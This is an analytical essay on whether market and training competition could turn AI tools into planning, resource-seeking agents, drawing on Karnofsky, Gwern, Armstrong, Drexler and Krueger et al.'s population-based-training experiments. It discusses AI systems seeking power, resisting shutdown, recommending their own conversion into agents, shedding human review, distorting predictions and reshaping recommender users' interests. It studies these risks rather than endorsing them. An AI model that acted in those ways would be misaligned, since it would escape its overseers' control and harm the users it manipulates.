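# Whether competitive selection turns AI tools into goal-directed resource seekers

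## The question and the three steps it depends on

AI systems could come to gather money, computing power or influence in two ways. First, a system with a goal might work out that resources would help and set about getting them. Second, many systems might compete for users and computing time. A few happen to behave in ways that bring in more of both, and people copy those few and drop the rest. After enough rounds, most of the surviving systems gather resources, although none of them worked out why that would be useful.

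Writers on AI risk usually discuss the reasoning system in terms of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things help with nearly any goal, so an agent will tend to pursue them whatever its goal is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, repeats the stock example of a machine that has to fetch coffee and so has a reason to stay on, because it can't fetch anything once it is switched off. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a system that manages a company's supply chain could acquire resources and keep its options open simply because both help it manage the supply chain. A separate argument concerns competition among many systems. Hendrycks (2023), for instance, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition will favour selfish AIs whether or not they have selfish intentions.

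A further conjecture connects the two dangers. Many AI systems only answer questions, rank items or apply rules, and have no plans of their own. If competition among such systems favours variants that plan ahead and collect resources as a means to their ends, selection among harmless-looking products would produce, without anyone intending it, the resource-seeking planner that theorists of instrumental convergence worry about.

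The one famous precedent is human evolution. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that natural selection, which does not plan, optimised so hard for reproduction that it eventually produced humans, who do. This happened in a single lineage after some four billion years, so it shows that selection can produce planners but is very little evidence of how readily it does so. Whether it would happen again matters because planners are harder to stop. Carlsmith contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which spreads and is hard to clean up but does not try to defeat the people cleaning it up.

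### Tools, habits and plans

A *tool* returns an answer, a score or a ranking and leaves the action to someone else. A search engine, for example, lists pages, and the user decides what to click. An *agent* takes a series of actions towards an outcome and adjusts as things change. For example, a travel assistant might book a flight and, if the airline cancels it, book another.

Both tools and agents can run on a *fixed policy*, a stored rule or habit that links situations to actions without working out consequences at the time. Carlsmith's example is pulling a hand off a hot stove. Both can also use *planning*, which is choosing an action by predicting and comparing the consequences of several, as people do when they arrange a trip from New York to San Francisco. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some chess-playing neural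 networks propose a move instantly from what they learned in training, while other chess programs first search a tree of possible continuations. Either kind is a tool if it only displays its best move. Whether a system plans is therefore a separate question from whether it is an agent.

The line between habit and planning is sometimes blurry. Bengio and colleagues describe what the instant chess network does as a form of implicit planning, and Carlsmith concedes that all complex thinking consists of simple if-then steps at some level. He asks that a system come close enough to using a model of the world to choose its actions that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. The game-playing program AlphaGo meets this standard, but a thermostat does not.

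A system is *goal-directed* if it steers towards an outcome by different routes when the usual route is blocked. A commuter who finds the road closed and takes a side street is goal-directed, whereas one driving purely on habit stops at the barrier. (Bengio and colleagues use the word more loosely, for anything that prefers one outcome to another. The stricter sense has the advantage that an observer can test it, by putting up a barrier.)

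A *myopic* system is built or trained to improve only its immediate result, with no credit for later effects. A shop assistant is in a similar position if they earn commission on today's sales and lose nothing when a customer never comes back.

*Instrumental reasoning* is working out that something is worth getting because it helps to reach a further goal. A teenager reasons this way when she saves up for driving lessons because the job she wants involves a van. *Resource seeking* is a wider term for any behaviour that gains money, computing power, access or influence, whether or not reasoning lies behind it. It includes an office asking for five per cent more every year out of habit.

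Plants can seek resources without planning. A seedling on a windowsill bends towards the glass because a growth hormone collects on the shaded side of the stem and makes the cells there lengthen more. This gets the seedling more light, the resource it needs most, but nothing in the plant compares possible futures. If the pot is turned round, the stem bends back towards the light, so even a simple rule can keep correcting towards a target, which is a weak sort of goal-directedness. Anything that could be called planning happened through selection, over generations in which seedlings that bent less towards the light did worse.

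OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is harder to classify. The company trained two teams of simulated players and rewarded them only for staying hidden or for spotting the other side, but the players also learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps in the arena and lock them in place. Carlsmith cites this as a rudimentary discovery of the value of resources, but adds that it is unclear how much planning the players did. They may have had something like a plan, or just a well-trained habit of grabbing ramps.

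### What selection needs

*Selection* is the process by which variants that do better by some measure survive, spread or find more buyers than others. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) gives the usual statement of its conditions. Individuals must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in this respect. Lewontin stresses that little else is required. Inheritance can be genetic or cultural, and resources need not be scarce. For example, two strains of bacteria in an excess of broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

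Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, loosens the conditions further in ways that matter for software. Variation need not be random, so the conditions can still be met when engineers design new versions on purpose. Biological theory also makes no fundamental distinction between natural and artificial selection, so the conditions can still be met when customers do the selecting.

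Web browsers, Hendrycks's example, meet all the conditions as products. They differed in speed and features. Each release kept much of the previous one, and rivals copied what worked, to the point that Microsoft's Edge is built on the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Browsers also differed in success, because users took up Chrome and abandoned Internet Explorer.

Whether trained neural networks undergo selection depends on the training method. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* (2024) describes neuroevolution, in which the individuals are neural networks that differ in traits such as their number of layers. Each network's performance on a task determines how well it reproduces, and a separate program copies the networks and adds mutations. Ordinary training resembles selection less closely, because it keeps no population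 and repeatedly adjusts a single network to improve its score. Selection in the full sense comes later, when developers compare finished models and reuse the designs, data and training environments behind the good ones. Hendrycks counts this reuse as inheritance even when the next model starts from scratch.

For firms, the variants are routines, or ways of doing business. A company carries its routines from one year to the next, competitors copy them, and profits determine which ones expand. Bankruptcy alone would probably not be enough for evolution by natural selection, because if nobody imitated the strong firms, closing the weak ones would only remove some of the existing routines. Godfrey-Smith considers a similar case, a population in which one type dies of disease faster than another while nobody reproduces, and he largely accepts that this is only a part of evolution by natural selection.

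It also matters whether people do the selecting. *Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes *breeder* settings, in which people decide which systems to copy and by what criteria, from *ecosystem* settings, in which systems spread through their own success at copying themselves or gaining resources. The three conditions can hold in both, but a breeder who notices an unwelcome trait can refuse to copy the systems that have it.

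### Three steps

The conjecture needs three things to be true:

1. Selection favours behaviour that serves longer-run results.
2. That behaviour comes from planning and not from a fixed policy.
3. The planners seek resources beyond what their task needs.

Step 1 depends on the *selection horizon*, the length of time over which a variant's results count before people or circumstances keep or drop it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a question-answering system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. Such a system might do well by making the world more predictable, which would be alarming. It would gain nothing from doing so if it were scored only on its current answer, though they warn that a prediction can still influence the event it predicts.

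Delay is also a disadvantage, even when the horizon is long. Godfrey-Smith describes two types of organism that both split in two, one every day and the other every second day. After ten days, a single individual of the fast type has become 1,024 and one of the slow type has become 32. The slow type would have to leave four offspring at each splitting, instead of two, to keep pace. Similarly, a variant that invests for later has to produce enough extra copies to make up for the delay whenever its rivals can copy themselves in the meantime.

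The argument for step 2 is that planning is a very general way to get results, particularly in complicated, unfamiliar environments that leave little room for trial and error. Carlsmith thinks planning is useful enough that it might emerge without developers intending it, even in a system optimised hard for a task as unlike agency as predicting text. But he also says that similar arguments would have led to wrong predictions in the past. For example, someone could easily have concluded that squirrels must think about the winter because they bury nuts for it. In his view, claims that AI will need an ability because humans use it for the same task have a poor track record.

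A more theoretical argument for step 2 is that optimisation removes inconsistent agents, because it penalises losses and an agent with inconsistent choices can accept a series of trades that guarantees a loss. The agents that remain will act as though they maximised *expected utility*, which means weighting the value of each outcome by its probability and picking the option with the highest total. Tarsney mentions this argument and is sceptical of it. Even if it were sound, it would not quite establish step 2, because an agent with good enough habits could also avoid sure losses without predicting anything.

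Step 3 involves instrumental convergence. Tarsney makes the idea precise by asking what an agent with randomly drawn final goals would more likely than not pursue. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is one of those things. But it is often impossible to tell which of two options, such as a laboratory or a fleet of lorries, gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, and in those cases the claim has no predictive value. It is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, but most software products are not in that position.

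A planner can also do harm without seeking resources or power. Carlsmith imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to town A and none to town B. It does not hack into extra computers to improve its calculations or resist the people who come to take over the controls. Whether a planner seeks resources depends on how easily it can get them as well as on its goal. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

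The human example is ambiguous on this point. Some critics of instrumental convergence argue that people seek power because evolution often rewarded power-seeking directly. If they are right, humans plan and also seek power, but planning did not cause the power-seeking. The same could be true of AI systems. Competition might spread a habit of acquiring users, data and computing time without steps 1 and 2, and the result would look more like the seedling than the schemer. That might still be a serious problem, but it would not be the one the conjecture describes.

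### What planning has to earn

A small invented example shows what step 2 requires. Take a population of systems that people copy in proportion to their success, round by round. A system with a fixed policy scores 1 on average. In a share *p* = 0.1 of situations its policy fails, and there a planner does better by *b* = 0.5. Planning also has a cost *c* in time and computing power, and the planner pays it in every situation, including the nine in ten where the habit would have done just as well. The planner's average score is then

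$$1 + pb - c$$

If *c* is 0.02, this comes to 1 + 0.05 − 0.02 = 1.03, an edge of 0.03 per round. The ratio of planners to habit-followers grows by a factor of 1.03 each time. Suppose planners start at 1% of the population, a ratio of 1 to 99. They reach half when

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.03^{t} = 1, \qquad t = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln 1.03} \approx 155$$

The growth is easy to miss at first. After 78 rounds, halfway there, planners still make up only about 9% of the population, so an observer could not conclude much from finding few planners early on.

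If *c* rises to 0.08 and nothing else changes, the planner scores 0.97 and its share halves roughly every 23 rounds. By round 155 about one system in 11,000 is a planner, which means planners have died out in any population of ordinary size. This agrees with a result Lewontin gives for competing types of pollen. If a type's advantage does not depend on how common it is, no stable mixture is possible and the inferior type disappears. In his evening primroses the advantage was 2.7 to 1, and the losing gene became ten times rarer in 2.3 generations. With a 3% advantage, the same drop takes about 78 generations.

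Planning does better than habit when *c* is below *pb*, which is 0.05 with these numbers. Cheaper computing could bring *c* below that threshold. A less predictable world could also favor planning, even at *c* = 0.08, if habits failed in more than 16% of situations. But people can retrain a fixed policy on its failures, which lowers *p*, and a planner's strongest competitor may well be a fixed policy improved in this way.

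The example holds *p*, *b* and *c* constant, although planners might put habit-followers at a greater disadvantage as they spread. Planners might also compete away one another's gains, which would make a lasting mixture of the two possible. The example also assumes that the benefit *b* arrives before anyone decides what to copy (step 1), and it leaves out resources (step 3). Nobody has measured how often stored habits fail (*p*), how much foresight is worth when they do (*b*), or what it takes to run (*c*) for AI systems in general. Cases from machine learning, biology, finance and the AI industry can help to estimate these quantities.

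## The proposal to keep AI as a tool, and the argument that competition would defeat it

One way to stop the conjecture from coming true would be to build AI only as a tool, however capable it becomes. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case for this in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), a critique of a research group concerned with dangerous AI. One of his objections was that the group took for granted that advanced AI would be an agent. A reader reposted this objection as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

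According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring options. Google Maps, his main example, scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like the route can change the settings or ignore it, and nothing in the software's design would lead it to trick anyone into taking it. Karnofsky thinks programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out in most or all modern software, so they could write a very advanced AI that leaves out the second step.

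An AI kept as a tool could still plan, as Google Maps does when it compares the predicted results of several routes, but it could not act on its plans. A plan to acquire more computers would have no effect unless a person carried it out.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, extends the idea to an economy of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can become as capable as any single general-purpose machine. Drexler is less strict than Karnofsky because he allows some services to be agents. A self-driving car would count as a service, provided its job ends when it has delivered the passenger.

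Drexler also thinks optimisation will tend to remove anything a component does off-task, because it wastes computing power. If he is right, competition works against step 3 of the conjecture, in which systems seek resources beyond the task. But he doesn't think services would keep general-purpose agents from appearing. He sees no sharp boundary between the two, and he expects people to build such agents "unless actively prevented", because so many want to.

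### The human reviewer as a bottleneck

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen argues that tools would lose to agents in any competitive market. Gwern thinks that agents are worth more because they don't have to wait for a human, and that the freedom to act also makes them more intelligent.

Suppose an AI system takes 10 minutes to do a job and a person then spends 10 minutes reviewing the result, for a total of 20 minutes. If developers make the AI ten times faster, the total falls only to 11 minutes, and no further improvement in the AI's speed can bring it below 10. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, the rule that speeding up one step of a process helps less and less as the other steps take up more of the total time. Removing the reviewer would have made the job twice as fast with the slow AI, but with the fast AI it cuts the total from 11 minutes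 to 1, so the incentive to remove the reviewer grows as the AI improves.

The strength of the incentive depends on whether the business needs each job done quickly or many jobs done each day. Only dropping or shortening the review can get the wait under 10 minutes, but the business can finish more jobs by hiring more reviewers. Ten reviewers working in parallel could check 60 jobs an hour, enough to keep up with the fast AI. Hiring wouldn't help in high-frequency trading, where each trade has to be fast. A firm that drafts contracts can accept an 11-minute wait, so it only has to decide whether the ten reviewers are worth their salaries.

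Human reviewers are worth paying for if they catch enough serious mistakes. If each job takes 10 minutes to review and they catch one serious mistake in every 50 jobs, each catch takes 500 minutes. The review then pays for itself if a mistake would cost the firm more than about eight hours of a reviewer's wages. A mistake in an office party invitation probably wouldn't cost that much, but one in a hospital prescription would. Making the AI faster doesn't change this calculation, but making it more accurate does. If it makes so few mistakes that reviewers catch only one in 5,000 jobs, each catch takes more than 800 hours.

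Firms can also check only some of the work. Reviewing one job in ten brings the average time down to 2 minutes, which saves nine-tenths of the time that reviewing nothing would save. Karnofsky himself expected something similar when an AI needs to collect data, with developers letting it skip particular steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked as intended. Each such decision might be sensible, but enough of them would turn the tool into an agent that people audit only occasionally.

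All of this assumes that the reviewer can tell good work from bad. Gwern describes how, in advanced chess, where a person and a chess program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, human errors, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Yudkowsky, replying to Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, imagines a program that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. People may be unable to confirm that the protein will fold as the program predicts except by making and testing it, which would take much longer than reading a report.

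Yudkowsky also disputes Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's input, because human advice would take too much time or add too little. This seems right, and it weakens the claim that tools are the normal case. But these programs can follow fixed rules without planning. The bottleneck therefore gives businesses a reason to let software act, which falls well short of establishing step 2, that planners do better than fixed policies.

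### Whether acting makes a system more intelligent

The second half of Gwern's argument implies that a company that kept its AI as a tool would get worse answers as well as slower ones. A system can learn more from the same effort if it chooses which parts of an input to examine, how long to compute, which examples to train on and which experiments to run.

If 1,000 stones are lined up in order of density, and all the stones beyond some unknown point will sink in a certain liquid, a system that tests stones at random needs roughly 1,000 tests to locate that point to within a stone or so. A system that tests the middle stone, and then keeps testing the middle of whichever part still contains the point, needs about 10, because each test halves the range and 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. For a permitted error of *ε*, choosing tests this way reduces the number needed from the order of 1/*ε*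 to the order of log(1/*ε*), a known result that Gwern cites for a toy problem of this kind.

AlphaGo is a larger-scale example. Its developers first trained it to predict the moves in a database of human Go games, which brought it to professional level. It then became superhuman by playing against itself, partly because self-play let it explore positions that were not in the database.

Choosing helps, but it doesn't always require much foresight. The halving procedure for the stones is a fixed policy that a beginner could program in a few lines. Gwern also uses "action" very broadly, to include attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives some parts of its input more weight than others. In this sense, a translation program acts when it gives more weight to the verb, but it is still a tool by the stricter definition of an agent given earlier. Nearly all of Gwern's examples concern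 choices inside the computation or the training process, and a company could allow those without letting the system send an email or spend money.

Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act and simply answer the question, so it can do whatever a tool can do. If *T* is the set of behaviours available to a tool, *A* is the larger set available to an agent, and *v* is the value of a behaviour to the user, then

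$$\max_{x \in A} v(x) \;\ge\; \max_{x \in T} v(x)$$

because adding options to a list can't lower the value of the best one.

The inequality is true, but it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while customers choose among the systems that developers manage to build. The result would apply to those systems only if deliberation were free, which it isn't. Gwern concedes that training a system to make all these choices can take much more computing power. An agent is the better choice only if acting adds more value than the extra computing costs, which is the same comparison as between *pb* and *c* for planners.

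Gwern also explicitly assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and that its horizon is long enough to make up for losses from exploring. These assumptions matter most where mistakes cause large losses. An agent that learns by trial and error which customer complaints to settle with a refund will issue some bad refunds first, which a tool that only suggests refunds won't do.

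The proof also leaves out liability. A driver who follows a navigation app's suggestion to turn the wrong way into a one-way street is probably at fault, whereas if the car makes the turn by itself, the manufacturer may have to pay. An agent that behaved exactly like a tool would avoid this problem, but a buyer needs some assurance that it will behave like one, and the proof establishes only that it could. Gwern accepts that legal regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will always be there.

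### A tool whose best plan is to become an agent

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong offers a different argument, which doesn't depend on competition. In *Tools want to become agents*, he supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources at hand. The most useful resource may be the AI itself, so for almost any goal, the best plan could be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The smarter the tool, the better this plan becomes. Someone reading the plan might not notice that it would make the tool an agent. The tool might propose copying its software into another machine as one step among many, or recommend an arrangement in which people consult it constantly and always do as it suggests.

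A tool can work out a plan for its own conversion into an agent and only display it, as some chess programs do with their moves. The objection that a system able to make such a plan must already be an agent therefore seems mistaken. It has some force against Armstrong's wording, since he describes the tool as motivated to make people convert it. But his argument holds without a motive, as long as the program ranks plans by how well they would work and a user follows the top one.

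It also needs a program that can consider such plans. Google Maps only compares routes, so it can't propose that the user let it drive. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested a different safeguard, telling the AI to do a finite task and stop. Armstrong replied that a tool that stops after suggesting a plan can still suggest one that turns it into an agent.

So Armstrong's argument applies to general-purpose advisers that already plan, and therefore assumes much of step 2. It adds a way for such an adviser to become an agent, by recommending that people make it one. Competition could then advance this plan if companies that took the advice did better than those that didn't.

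### What could stay a tool without regulation

The computer scientist Boaz Barak disagrees with Gwern about where intelligence comes from. He thinks a language model gets most of its intelligence from being trained to predict a huge, fixed body of text, because a model can't go through trillions of training steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. For GPT-3.5, the model behind early versions of ChatGPT, he estimates that prediction took up 99.9% of the computing effort. The part that makes it a chatbot or an agent is a thin, specialised layer on top. He doesn't deny that agents are useful or that people will build them.

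This is a good reply to the claim that tools must be less intelligent. It gives much less comfort to anyone who wants AI to stay a tool. If the layer that turns a predictor into an agent costs a thousandth of the total, then any company with a good predictor can have an agent for almost nothing extra. Barak's division of labour could easily survive competition, but the products built on it would not have to be tools. (The 99.9% describes one generation of models, and the share falls if developers spend more on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.)

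Spreadsheets are a more encouraging case. They have been sold in a competitive market since the late 1970s and still calculate what the user asks for, and no law was needed to keep them as tools. The discussion under Armstrong's post mentions compilers and contact-management software as other tools that never became agents. The bottleneck example suggests why. A spreadsheet recalculates instantly, and the user spends almost all of the time deciding what to put in it. Removing the user would save that time, but it would also remove the only one who knows what the calculation is for.

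That protection lasts only while nothing else can do the person's part. An AI agent that can decide what to model and fill in the cells might replace the user, even though the spreadsheet would remain the same tool.

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a *Scientist AI*, a powerful system designed not to act. One component would generate theories to explain observations, a second would use those theories to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. Scientists could use the system to speed up research. Developers could also use it as a guardrail, by having it estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability was too high.

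It would probably struggle as a research assistant against a rival that ran its own experiments, at least in fields where experiments are quick and a machine can carry them out. Its prospects as a guardrail look better, because it would replace the slow human reviewer. If it checked each job in 6 seconds, the fast AI's total time would fall from 11 minutes to 1.1. A company would have good reason to pay for that if it bore the cost of accidents, but much less if the harm fell on strangers who couldn't sue, so regulation would be needed in those cases.

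Drexler's AI services are more likely to survive competition than Karnofsky's pure tools, because they can include agents wherever speed matters. Drexler expects competition to force people to hand over fast, tactical decisions, such as missile guidance, to AI. But he thinks people will keep making strategic decisions, since an AI that could make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options. Human choice also adds little delay when a strategy takes much longer to carry out than to choose. If a company takes a day to choose a strategy and 90 days to carry it out, eliminating the day of human choice saves about 1% of the total time.

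Drexler's claim that selection removes off-task behaviour is weaker. It holds when the behaviour harms the developer and brings no benefit. But he also warns that if developers compete on demand for their systems' outputs, advice optimised for appeal will often be harmful. An AI adviser that brings customers back more often than they need is gathering a resource, and its seller may not consider that off-task. YouTube's switch from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which Gwern gives as an example of an agent replacing a tool, raises the same problem.

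Karnofsky's version of the proposal is the most vulnerable to this argument. When people told him that developers would race to build agents in order to gain power, he answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed. He proposed security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may well be right, but this means tools would need protection from competition. Companies have moved towards agents since 2023, and *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to a book on AI risk, explains that agents make business sense and users want them.

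### How much money is at stake

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy would give up by sticking to tools. It compares two extreme scenarios from 2025 to 2045. In *Tool World*, AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In *Agent World*, AI agents can do people's jobs, and companies can make more of them by buying computing power. Output in the two worlds is

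$$Y_{\text{tool}} = K^{\alpha}\,(A L_H)^{1-\alpha}, \qquad Y_{\text{agent}} = K^{\alpha}\,\big(A\,(L_H + \omega L_{AI})\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

where *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of technology, *L<sub>H</sub>* is the number of human workers, *L<sub>AI</sub>* is the number of AI agents and *ω* is how many workers one agent is worth. Sytsma sets *α* at 0.35. If there were as many agents as people and each was worth one worker, the effective workforce would double and output would rise by a factor of 2 to the power of 0.65, or about 57%, before counting any effect on research.

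Across 1,000 simulations with different assumptions, growth averaged 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. By 2045, the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times as large as the Tool World economy. A few extreme runs raise that average, some of which end with an economy several orders of magnitude larger. The median growth rates, 2.0% and 4.6%, would still compound over twenty years to an Agent World economy about 1.65 times as large.

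Agent World does better partly because of how the model is built. As Sytsma points out, the size of the human population limits Tool World but not Agent World. The model also assumes that the agents are safe and that the transition is smooth. Even so, Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2% of the runs, in which agents were inefficient and short of computing power. Growth also improved only marginally where agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce.

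Sytsma also calculates that the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as safety and stability, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times current annual GDP to make up for the lost growth, depending on attitudes to risk. A society that feared a catastrophe could reasonably decide that the benefits were worth that much. But a single company that kept to tools would bear the whole cost of its own slower growth, while most of the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe would go to everyone else, including its competitors.

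## An experiment in which selection made short-sighted learners act for the future

The first of the conjecture's three steps is the easiest to test in a laboratory. A researcher can build learners that get credit only for immediate rewards, make them compete, and see whether they start to give up immediate rewards for later ones. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran this test on very simple learning programs in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Programs that learned alone stayed short-sighted, as their design implied, but those in large competing populations often did not.

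The title refers to programs that change the data they will later have to handle. A news recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by getting better at predicting, or by changing its readers or driving some of them away until the remaining clicks are easy to predict. The second method improves the score only later, so a myopic recommender should ignore it. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *hidden* when it exists but the learner behaves as if it did not. They worried that developers who rely on myopia to hide an incentive might accidentally reveal it just by changing the training procedure.

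### Copying the best fifth

The change they studied was *population-based training*, a method that tunes neural networks' settings while training them. Many learners run in parallel, each improving by its own learning rule. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, a program ranks them and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate (how much a learner changes at each update), and the learners continue training.

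A copy inherits the better learner's settings and everything it has learned, so selection acts directly on behaviour. This is breeder selection, although the breeders choose only the criterion and a program does the rest. In these experiments, the criterion came from the rewards or errors the learners were already training on, so nobody added a preference for patience.

### A game against one's past self

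The main test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. Here the learner's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did last round, defecting now pays 1/2 more than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by 1. If *c<sub>t</sub>* is 1 when the learner cooperates in round *t* and 0 when it defects, its reward is

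$$r_t = c_{t-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}c_t - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A learner that cooperates in a share *q* of rounds therefore averages (*q* − 1)/2 in the long run, which rises from −1/2 for constant defection to 0 for constant cooperation.

Cooperating lowers a learner's reward by 1/2 in the current round and raises it by 1 in the next. A learner that multiplies the next round's reward by a discount factor *γ* should cooperate if *γ* is above 1/2. Krueger and colleagues set *γ* to zero, so their learners should defect. Each learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting, and the learning rule made an action more likely when its immediate reward was high.

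On their own, the learners almost always defected. Under population-based training they often came to cooperate if the population was large and the interval between rounds of selection was short. The experiments used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner by chance, and copying then preserves it. A shorter interval gives selection more opportunities to act, while the learning rule keeps pushing each learner back towards defection. According to *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, 20 to 40 learners are enough for consistent gains in ordinary use, so some of these populations were far larger than most developers would need.

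Longer intervals made selection less effective at favouring patience, which may seem surprising if selection favours patience by counting results over a longer time. But the program ranked learners only by their reward in the last round of each interval, so a longer interval made selection rarer without lengthening the selection horizon.

### How a one-round score can favour patience

Cooperation spread even when the interval was a single step. The reward in any round depends partly on the previous move, which the same learner made with much the same policy. A learner that usually cooperates has usually just cooperated, which adds 1 to its score. Its expected score in one round is (*q* − 1)/2, the same as its long-run average.

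A defector can still briefly outscore the cooperators. Krueger and colleagues describe five learners that all cooperate and earn 0, until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 because it cooperated in the previous round, so the program copies it over one of the others. The new defector then also earns 1/2, because the learner it replaced had just cooperated. The original defector earns −1/2, and the program replaces it with a copy of the new one. If the example continues under the same rules, both defectors earn −1/2 in the third round and the three cooperators have the top score. From then on the program copies only cooperators, and no defectors remain after the fifth round.

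Something similar could happen among firms. A garage that always services its equipment will look good in almost any month, even to an investor who checks only that month's profit. Short review periods don't have to favour short-sighted firms, as long as firms rarely change their habits just before a review.

The benefit has to appear by the time of the review, though. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes the method as greedy and gives the learning rate as an example. People who set this rate by hand often keep it high for much of the training before lowering it. Lowering it early tends to bring a quick gain, so a procedure that copies whichever learner is currently ahead can end up with a worse network. In the game, a learner that gives up some reward gets twice as much back within one round. The experiment is much weaker evidence about sacrifices that take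 a hundred rounds to bring a benefit.

Krueger and colleagues thought two mechanisms were involved and tested each in a separate experiment. The more obvious one is that selection can depend on results over a longer period than the learner considers. To isolate it, they replaced the copying with a second learning algorithm that adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the whole interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step.

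The other mechanism, which doesn't need competition, is the correlation between a learner's policy and its previous move. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated it with *Q-learning*, a method that keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, and the learner would defect. But a learner that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which pulls the average for defecting towards −1/2, and mostly cooperates after cooperating, which pulls the average for cooperating towards 0.

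In three of five runs, the Q-learner kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. While it was cooperating, its occasional defections earned high rewards, which made defecting look better. Once it defected regularly, the rewards fell and cooperating looked better again. Its average rewards for cooperating and for defecting both stayed around −0.07. Setting (*q* − 1)/2 equal to −0.07 gives a cooperation rate of *q* = 0.86, which fits the observed rate.

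This result is fragile. In 30 runs, including the first five, only 10 learners mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues had given each learner a favourable start by inventing a memory of a bad result from defecting and setting its previous move to "cooperate". Without such a start, the learner always defected. Some learners were still cooperating after 50,000 steps, but nobody has proved that they would do so indefinitely.

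Theory gives a reason to expect them to hover instead of settling. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies situations that respond to a learner's whole policy as well as to its actions. For example, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car because they know cars of its type are timid. Bell and colleagues proved that learners of the Q-learning type can settle on a policy only if each action under that policy is the best one available, given that the learner has that policy. Steady cooperation with one's past self fails this condition because a single defection would always earn more reward.

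*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites this result as a reason to develop learners that evaluate policies more directly, instead of only estimating the value of individual actions. Population-based training already does this crudely, since it copies or discards each learner as a whole. That may be why it produced cooperation without the special start that Q-learning needed.

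### Predictions and news readers

A second test used a learner that only makes predictions. Each round, it predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round, and therefore easy to predict.

The second number has a variance of 1, so predicting 0.5 instead of 0 raises the expected squared error from 1 to 1.25. It also lets the learner avoid an expected error equal to the first number's variance, *σ*², one round later. The distortion therefore lowers the total expected error if *σ*² is above 0.25. Learners that trained alone almost never distorted their predictions this way, but large populations under selection often did.

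This result raises a difficulty for Karnofsky's proposal to keep AI as a tool. The learner only returns two numbers, so it is a tool by any definition, yet selection led it to give worse answers in order to make its later predictions easier. It could do this only because its answers affected what it had to predict next. Many useful tools also affect what they will have to predict, including any whose users act on the answers.

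Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network learned to predict which article each visitor would click, and the simulation showed the network's choice in the top position. Users became more interested in whatever topic they were shown. They also became more likely to return if the top article interested them, and less likely if it didn't. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps.

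Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests drift faster and further, and made the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up the whole audience.

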